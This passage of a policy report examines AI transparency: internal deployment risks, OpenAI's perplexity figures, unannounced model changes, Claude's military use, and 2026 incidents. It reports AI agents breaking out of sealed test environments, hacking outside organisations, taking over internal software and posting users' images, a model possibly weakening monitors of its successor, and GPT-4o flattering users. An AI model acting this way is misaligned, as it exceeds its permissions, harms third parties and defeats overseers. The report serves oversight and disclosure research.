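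Such estimates may be too generous. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models completing much shorter research tasks than forecasts based on benchmarks predict. Benchmark tasks need a clear right answer that a computer can check, and real research is messier. Publishing figures on internal use can therefore calm fears as well as raise them. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has released less of it.

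### Two definitions of internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues instead count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" inside the company, even if outsiders can use it too. These are tasks that materially shape the company's AI research, development or core infrastructure, and they include writing machine-learning code, generating training data, evaluating models and doing safety research.

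The two definitions disagree about some important cases:

| Case | Exclusive use (Stix and colleagues) | Privileged tasks (Charnock and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model writes the code for training its successor | Yes | Yes |
| A model on public sale does the same job | No | Yes |
| An unreleased model plans the company's lobbying | Yes | No |
| An unreleased model sits in storage and nobody uses it | No | No |

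Under the first definition, a model stops counting as internally deployed on the day of its release, even if it keeps writing the same training code with the same permissions. A company could also escape a rule based on this definition by giving one outside partner access. Read literally, the definition stopped covering Mythos Preview once Anthropic gave it to its launch partners.

The second definition closes that gap but leaves out unreleased models that give the company an advantage in politics, finance or law. It also depends on what "materially" means, which the developer would usually be the first to decide. It is still the better starting point for disclosure rules, because it covers a model for as long as the model does sensitive work. A rule could also cover any unreleased model that is much more capable than the public ones, whatever the company's staff use it for.

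Neither definition covers a model in storage, which matters because someone could steal it.

### How a model can do harm before release

In January 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, argued for earlier oversight. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes several dangers that exist before any customer has access to a model.

The first risk is theft. A developer can shut down a public service or tell its staff to stop using a model, but as long as the weights exist, a criminal or a foreign government can try to copy them. METR therefore regards training as harder to reverse than either internal use or release.

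Employees could also misuse the model. They are far fewer and easier to vet than the public, but some may have access to a helpful-only version, which lacks the safeguards in the released product. An employee with a political or financial motive could get help from it that the released product would refuse to give. The company's leaders could misuse the model too, and the ordinary controls on staff might not stop them.

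A model may also pursue goals that nobody intended. The damage it can do depends heavily on its permissions. A customer's chatbot usually can't access the developer's own systems, but Stix and colleagues describe internal models that might read and change the company's code, then run the result on its chips. If such a model helps to train its successor, it could alter the training data or weaken the software that monitors both models. Human review is the usual protection, but models may write code faster than people can check it.

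When Stix and colleagues wrote this in 2025, they acknowledged that they had no public evidence about the permissions of internal models. The general danger is less speculative now that OpenAI's own models have broken into another company's systems. That break-in doesn't show that a model has sabotaged its successor, which would be harder to do and to detect.

The last danger is a concentration of power. If one company could automate most of its research in secret, it might gain economic or political influence before a government noticed. Stix and colleagues worry that this could eventually disrupt democratic institutions. Their argument depends on AI research speeding up a great deal and competitors staying behind for long enough to matter, so this danger is the most uncertain of the four. METR makes the more modest point that people need time to prepare. For example, people who know that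 a model can produce photorealistic images of any scene have reason to distrust a shocking photograph, and are harder to fool than if only the developer knew.

### Why a check at release comes too late

Governments often require tests before a company can sell a product. That works well for a car or a child's toy because most of the danger is to the people who use it, so an untested car in a locked factory poses little threat to the public.

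Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, gives it to staff in February, tests it for dangerous abilities in June and releases it in July. The June tests can protect customers, but they come too late to prevent an employee from misusing the model in March or a thief from copying it in April. A rule that applies only at release never takes effect if the company decides in June never to sell the model, as some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed for the strongest models.

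The tests may also examine a different system from the one staff use. Customers get a version with refusals, filters and few permissions, while staff may use one with weaker safeguards and access to the company's code. A good result for the public version is then poor evidence about the internal one. Stix and colleagues add that a company has less commercial reason to make the internal version safe, because its mistakes don't drive customers away. This is only partly true, since a model that damages the company's own code also costs it money.

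METR recommends testing models before widespread internal use at the latest, as well as before release. It also recommends forecasting what the next model will be able to do and protecting the weights better. It compares AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments require security long before anyone uses them.

Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use shows that checking a model at that stage is practical, but a day leaves very little time to find rare or well-hidden faults.

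METR concedes that keeping a model secret provides some security, because thieves are less likely to target something they don't know exists. But a company can disclose its rules for internal use, and how it would respond to a dangerous ability, without publishing a description of every new model.

### The gap between internal and public models

Developers seldom announce when they start using a model internally, so most of the evidence about the gap between internal use and release comes from isolated cases. In one of the earliest, cited by Stix and colleagues, an Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company had a model that was just as capable. Outsiders could not compare the two models at the time.

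In July 2025, months before the planned release, OpenAI announced a model that had solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The company published the solutions, and three former medallists it had recruited graded them and agreed on the score. The olympiad's own markers did not grade them, but any mathematician could read the proofs.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. The Next Web reported that they included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. Passing this check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean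 version could contain errors.

Mathematics is unusual because outsiders can check the result without using the model. They still can't tell how many problems the model failed to solve, how much computation it used or how much help it had from people. A correct proof also reveals little about whether the model follows instructions or would misuse its access to the company's systems.

Broader measurements also suggest that public models are an incomplete guide to AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, discusses a study in which METR examined Anthropic's research from inside the company. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. The internal models make it much harder to argue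 that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

METR's range is wide, which is a reason for caution, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress. But anyone who estimates the pace of AI from released products alone is using out-of-date data, and the delay matters most when progress is speeding up.

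### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the results of one internal measurement for its models since GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Frontier developers typically treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

The measurement applies to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text. To test it, the developer takes text that it has kept out of the training data and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then:

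log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Developers also call log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The logarithms are about −0.69, −0.22 and −2.30. The log-perplexity is the negative of their average, 3.22 / 3, or about 1.07. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.9, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.9 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

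OpenAI measured its models on code from its own internal codebase. The last two columns below convert its figures, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual. The "typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
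| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | below 0.80 | below 2.2 | above 45% |
| Model that began to answer open mathematical questions | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

Small differences in log-perplexity add up over a long text. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell by 0.08, which makes a correct passage of 100 tokens about 3,000 times as probable. Even so, nobody can tell a model's abilities from its log-perplexity. Pachocki stresses that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which value. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he also concedes that OpenAI doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 and may not be testing for it.

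#### How fast the loss is falling

Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) presented METR's analysis of the figures, which cover 13 models. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the values and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the calculation.

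If the new rate continued, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate. But this sevenfold speedup depends on what happened in the slow period. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The old rate therefore averages a sharp fall up to GPT-4 with a long period of hardly any progress, so almost any recovery would look fast by comparison.

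gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation for the recovery. OpenAI had struggled for about two years to scale up its pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model in early 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas and used computing power that it already had. The fall would then be partly a one-off. OpenAI's explanation is similar. It attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, although it says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

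The average fall is slower over a longer period. If the model at 0.76 dates from around September 2026, the log-perplexity has fallen by 0.15 in the three and a half years since GPT-4, or about 0.04 a year, which is twice METR's old rate. The recent fall is real on either calculation, but there are too few models to know yet whether a pace seven times the old one will last.

The measurement could also be misleading. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token covers more text and is harder to predict. A model as good as GPT-4 would then score 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide progress between 2023 and 2025 and exaggerate the later acceleration. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested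 that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test dataset is small. thezvi doubts that this explains the whole pattern.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing a few more numbers, including the loss per character of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and the margin of error for each model. Results on a second dataset would show whether the models had improved generally or mainly at predicting OpenAI's own code. The date each training run ended, and the compute it used, would help separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

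#### What outsiders learned

Before November, outsiders could test OpenAI's products, but they couldn't measure the effects of pretraining separately from those of post-training, which is everything the company does to a model after pretraining. The new figures suggest that OpenAI's progress between early 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, and that pretraining then improved quickly. They also show that the company has an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest release.

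gw is right that people who followed the industry closely could have guessed some of this from interviews and rumours. They couldn't have known how large the change was, and many observers believed that pretraining had stopped delivering gains. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that it hadn't. By then, the faster progress had been under way for about nine months.

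OpenAI acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where it stood, but said this mattered less than agreeing on safety measures. It proposed that developers commit not to go below a certain loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. The figures also benefited OpenAI by advertising a strong unreleased model while the company was raising money, and a company that has just made fast progress has less to fear from a comparison.

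Microsoft measured its own MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset and got 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026). On 4 December, Anthropic published its own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, described this as a response in kind and wrote that laboratories rarely share such data. OpenAI's disclosure had led two competitors to disclose something within two weeks, which is some evidence that developers stay silent partly because they fear being the only one to speak.

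The number works less well as a limit. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to write code or solve scientific problems. A company could stay within a limit and still make its model much more capable. Developers also use different training data and tests. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists these among the weaknesses that OpenAI's post admits. Microsoft's AI chief said companies' scores are not directly comparable, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki proposed no first limit and no date.

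### What developers could report about internal use

Perplexity measures capability, so it can't show what a company uses its unreleased models for, what permissions they have or who monitors them. Charnock and colleagues propose a fuller set of disclosures in four categories. The table lists some of these disclosures.

| Category | Sample disclosures | Possible cost to the developer | Public summary | Private detail |
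|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research; share of computing power that goes to running internal models | Reveals research strategy and new training runs; may push competitors to speed up | Broad differences and rounded figures | Exact use of computing power; relation to other models, made public after a short delay |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to the training system that an expert reviews | Reveals valuable methods; invites criticism if people check little of the work | General kinds of task | Which parts of training the models work on, and how independently |
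| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to make a model fool its monitors; results of tests for misbehaviour | Shows attackers, or a misbehaving model, where the weak points are | Redacted description of the safeguards | How the monitors work and where they failed |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; what the company does when it sees worrying behaviour | Exposes poor procedures; may discourage the company from looking for problems | Main rules and procedures | Details of access and audits |

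The private details would go to a regulator or a trusted evaluator. Charnock and colleagues consider most of the drawbacks manageable under this arrangement, partly because companies have already published almost every kind of information in the table. For example, OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview while withholding the model.

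For companies unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues pick out four disclosures that they expect to be useful at little cost:

- the behaviours that the company watches for, and its planned responses
- the broad differences in capability between internal and public models
- the safety measures that apply to internal models
- the share of changes to the training system that a human expert reviews, and how

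Outsiders would probably learn the most from the last of these. Suppose models and staff together make 10,000 changes a month to the software that trains the next model. If experts review 95% of them, 500 go through without expert review. If experts review 40%, 6,000 do, and the company depends heavily on its automatic monitors. A competitor would learn almost nothing from the percentage.

Charnock and colleagues are too willing to spare companies embarrassment. They suggest that evaluators could keep reviews confidential to protect a company's reputation, which might make it more willing to cooperate. But damage to a company's reputation is one of the few consequences that the public can impose. A description of how a monitor works should stay private because an attacker could use it, but the public has a good claim to know when a company has no monitor at all. For now, Charnock and colleagues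 would let developers choose between public and private disclosure, even though developers have an obvious interest in treating embarrassing information as if it were dangerous to release.

System cards are a convenient place for this information, but a company may publish none for a model it never releases, and internal use keeps changing between releases. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. Companies could reuse some of the confidential summaries that California and New York require. A fixed date is easier to enforce than a duty to report "significant" changes, which depends on the company noticing and admitting them. Still, models can improve a lot in 90 days. At the rate METR calculated for 2026, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models would fall by almost 0.04 between two reports, nearly half the difference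 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Readers would also have to take much of each report on trust. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement would remain on record if the truth came out later. The risk of later exposure may deter outright lies, but it does less to prevent vague or missing answers. The truth about an internal model also comes out only if an employee, an investigator or an evaluator with access can reveal it.

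## Unannounced model changes and undisclosed customers

Outsiders usually learn the most about a model in the weeks around its release, when the developer publishes a system card and researchers run their first tests. After that, the developer can change the model under the same name and sell it to customers the public never hears about.

### What can change under one name

A developer can change several parts of a product such as ChatGPT or Claude separately. Further training changes the model's weights. A single edit can change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Routing software decides which server, and sometimes which model, answers a request, so the company can send easy questions to a cheaper model. The company can also make filters stricter or looser, or change the computing budget, which limits how long the model reasons before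 it answers. Only further training alters the model itself, but users may experience any of these changes as a different model.

Developers make many small changes, and nobody would read an announcement of each one. Announcing a change to a safeguard could also show attackers where to look. But as unannounced changes accumulate, the documents written at release describe the product less and less accurately. Americans for Responsible Innovation called this "documentation drift" in *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, which compared seven models on 21 measures around the start of 2025. Its main example was an update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic published much better test scores without explaining what had produced them. Anthropic kept the old name, so many programmers began calling the new version "Claude 3.6". The group also listed GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 but gave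 no details, so its examples establish that the problem exists without measuring how large it is.

Unannounced changes make outside tests hard to use. Suppose a university tests how a chatbot responds to suicidal users in March and publishes the results in September. If the company retrained the model in May, the study describes a version that is no longer available. The company can say it has fixed any fault, and critics can't test the old version to see what changed. A good result is just as unreliable, because people may keep citing it after the model has become worse.

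A user harmed by the chatbot faces a similar problem. Someone who stopped taking medication on a chatbot's advice may have saved the conversation, but it won't show which weights, instructions and filters were running. Asking the same question again proves little, because the version may have changed and a model's answers vary anyway. Only the company's records could show whether the advice was a rare accident or a fault that affected many users that week.

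### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users over 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered people, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced anger and doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

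The new version did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the new version anyway. By Sunday the company could see the problem. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the older version, a process that took about 24 hours.

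Someone who used GPT-4o every day that week would therefore have talked to the old version, then the new one, then the new one with different instructions, and then the old one again. While OpenAI was switching versions, two people asking the same question at the same moment could have reached different models.

OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. All 13 companies received credit in the transparency index for keeping a log of changes, but this case shows that such a log may contain little useful information. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations. That is better than announcing only important changes, because in April the company misjudged which changes were important. Users noticed this fault within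 days, but a less obvious one, such as slightly worse medical advice, might have lasted much longer.

### Claude in 2025 and 2026

Sometimes the developer doesn't know that its product has changed. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that one bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, that rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

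The effect depended on where a customer used the model. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others saw none, and their reports seemed to contradict each other. Outside testers would have struggled to notice the early stage, because at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 100 unrelated requests has a 45% chance of never reaching a wrong server.

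Anthropic's own tests also missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls slowed the investigation by limiting which conversations engineers could read. Users had begun complaining in early August. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) that it had found the causes, and it published the full account five days later. The account is unusually detailed, which makes it believable. Anthropic also stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but outsiders cannot check that.

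The best-documented case of 2026 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort of medium instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but slightly less capable answers |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive behaviour after a session had been idle for over an hour |
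| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic explained the lower reasoning effort in a message inside the product and let users switch back, so that change wasn't secret. The company also says it never intentionally degrades its models. It knowingly accepted slightly weaker answers in exchange for speed, so this is true only if "models" excludes the settings around them, a distinction that may not matter to a programmer whose code got worse.

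None of the three changes affected the API, the interface through which programmers send requests directly to a model. An evaluator who tested Claude that way would have found nothing wrong. Testing Claude Code itself would have taken a lot of work. If the 3% drop meant solving 77% of tasks instead of 80%, an outsider would need about 1,400 tasks before the change and another 1,400 after it to have even a 50% chance of a statistically clear result. (Using the same tasks both times would reduce the number.)

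Developers could make such changes easier to trace by giving every answer a version number that covers the weights, system prompt, filters and settings. A dated public list could describe each version without explaining how the filters work. Researchers could then report exactly what they had tested, and harmed users could find out whether others had received the same version. Version numbers would also make it easier to identify the users affected by a bug once it was found, though they wouldn't reveal bugs the company hadn't noticed.

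### Claude in US military operations

Anthropic was open about working with the US military, but the public did not know what the military was using Claude for. As Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company said in June 2024 that its models were running on classified government networks. In July 2025, it was one of four companies to sign contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War.

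In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. On 13 February, the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a data company with large Pentagon contracts. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation as well as in preparing for it, but Axios could not establish what Claude had done (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026).

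Anthropic told Axios it could not comment on whether any specific operation had involved Claude, and that all users had to follow its usage policies. A senior official said Anthropic had asked whether the raid used its software, which made the Pentagon worry that the company might disapprove. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir beyond routine technical matters.

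In an existing contract dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department was using Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis and simulation. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

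Hours later, the United States attacked Iran, and the military reportedly used Claude again. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Claude helped make intelligence assessments, identify targets and simulate battles. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which includes Claude, in a campaign that struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, the Pentagon did not answer questions about Maven's role, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. US Central Command did say that it was using a range of AI tools, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

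The reporting is good evidence that the military used Claude in both operations, but much weaker evidence of what Claude did. Maven can suggest targets, track supplies and summarise intelligence, but the public doesn't know how much of this work Claude performed, how often it was wrong or how carefully people checked its output.

More details emerged in court. In March, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed it to keep the company's products out of military contracts. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a California judge found one designation to be unlawful retaliation. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the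 government gave the court evidence that Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its rules. That objection is hard to reconcile with the company's denial in February, unless Anthropic made it later or was discussing a hypothetical operation.

The Pentagon was also concerned about model changes. It dropped a claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court still counted against Anthropic the fact that the company had trained the model and could in theory update it.

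In November, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By May, it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems, as Harris and Cho note. People learned about Claude's role through leaks, a public quarrel and two lawsuits. If the eight companies stay on good terms with the Pentagon, the public may learn much less about how it uses their models.

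### Why developers keep uses confidential

Classification is a developer's strongest reason not to disclose how customers use its models. Revealing details of a military operation can be a crime and can endanger soldiers. The developer's staff may not know the details themselves. When Palantir builds Claude into its own product, for example, Anthropic may see little of what Palantir's customers do with it. Ordinary business contracts can also require confidentiality. A bank might not want competitors to know which jobs it is automating, and a hospital has to protect its patients' records.

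These reasons don't justify hiding everything. A developer could publish the number of government agencies it serves, the general kinds of work they do with its models, and any restrictions it has lifted for them. In February, Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to let military users work without many of the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. A system card that reports tests of only the public version is poor evidence about how the military version behaves.

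A source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always followed the company's usage policy. Without an independent check, the public can't tell whether that confidence is justified. Legislators with security clearance could examine the details in private and question both the company and the Pentagon.

### What companies publish about effects on the public

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016, has studied what developers disclose about the effects of their models after release. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports about 13 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but not xAI. The review covered four practices, which Pratt and Tanjaya divided into 19 activities, according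 to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*.

| Practice | Progress by leading organisations, 2025–2026 | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about usage | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

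Partnership on AI's summary rates the rest of the field as both "limited" and "moderate" on usage. The ratings also measure progress, so an organisation that started with almost nothing could improve a lot and still disclose little. The ratings are therefore compatible with the transparency index's low scores for usage and impact.

The report found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers report child sexual abuse material, for example, but the extent of other misuse is unknown. They also report environmental effects in different ways, so companies are hard to compare.

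Commercial incentives probably explain part of this pattern, as they do for capability and risk scores. Interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) indicate that companies often give social-impact disclosures low priority unless they help sell a product or satisfy a regulation. The same study found that outside researchers examine bias and harmful content more thoroughly than developers do. But outsiders can't count how often people misuse a model, because they can't see users' conversations with it.

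Companies can publish such totals and still protect customers' privacy. Partnership on AI concluded that developers who host their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. Tracking use is harder when people download a model, or when it runs inside another company's product or on a classified network.

Partnership on AI also warns that, under voluntary commitments and recent laws, companies increasingly share information through private channels. Its researchers reviewed public documents, so they couldn't measure how much more companies now share privately. Private reports suit hazardous details but are less useful for harms that ordinary people could avoid. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 10,000, a regulator that knows this can press the company to fix it, but patients and doctors can't take precautions until somebody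 tells them.

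## Incidents disclosed late, and the employees who speak up

A warning about a fault helps only people who get it in time. In 2026, AI agents from several developers entered other organisations' computer systems, often while the developers were testing how well the models could hack. In some cases, the public did not learn of the intrusion for months.

Victims need to know within hours or days so they can change passwords and look for damage. Other developers need to know soon afterwards so they can search their own tests for the same fault. Legislators and the public can wait a little longer for a full account, but a developer that takes too long may train or release another model before anyone can object.

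### The main cases

| Developer and system entered | Event (2026) | Developer learned | Victim or government told | Public disclosure | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Late July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: outside companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | The press, then Google confirmed it |
| OpenAI: an abandoned German website | Several weeks, from June or earlier | Possibly by June | Unclear | Early September | Outside researchers |
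| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Meta: outside systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August | Apparently Meta |

The developer seems to have disclosed first in only two of the six cases, Anthropic's and Meta's. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* reports that most such incidents became public weeks or months late.

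The table leaves out some smaller or less clear cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two outside testers disclosed further cases on 4 August. One, the UK's AI Security Institute, had documented 19 actions by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm* reports that the technology chief of the cloud company Modal Labs told Reuters in late July that OpenAI's model had exploited a customer's code on Modal's platform.

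In late September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It also disclosed 53 cases in which agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites. A month earlier, OpenAI had assured readers that the Hugging Face activity had not affected customer data. That assurance covered only one incident, so both statements can be true, but anyone who took it as a general assurance was mistaken.

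### When the company did not know

A developer can't disclose an incident it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's case fits this explanation best. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the company's models had hacked into three companies undetected. According to Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free*, Anthropic found the intrusions after the Hugging Face incident, when it reviewed its own tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off.

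Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement. If its account is accurate, nearly all of the delay since April was because Anthropic didn't know what had happened. Anthropic deserves credit for looking, but it might not have looked if OpenAI had not made its announcement. This is one of the best arguments for disclosing incidents promptly, even when the victim already knows.

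OpenAI also didn't know at first that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the sequence. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, and on 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

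Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that puts the delay at roughly ten days, counted from the start of the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face less than a day after making the connection and told the public after about a day, which is fast.

But OpenAI's employees had seen parts of the problem much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw one agent using an improvised message board and others accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert, traced it to a test of hacking ability, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. A second alert, on 5 July, showed that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. OpenAI took the software offline and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next day.

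OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance at the time. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company did not know about the attack on Hugging Face, but some employees knew about the behaviour that preceded it, and that information didn't reach the people who could have acted on it.

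### When the company was still investigating

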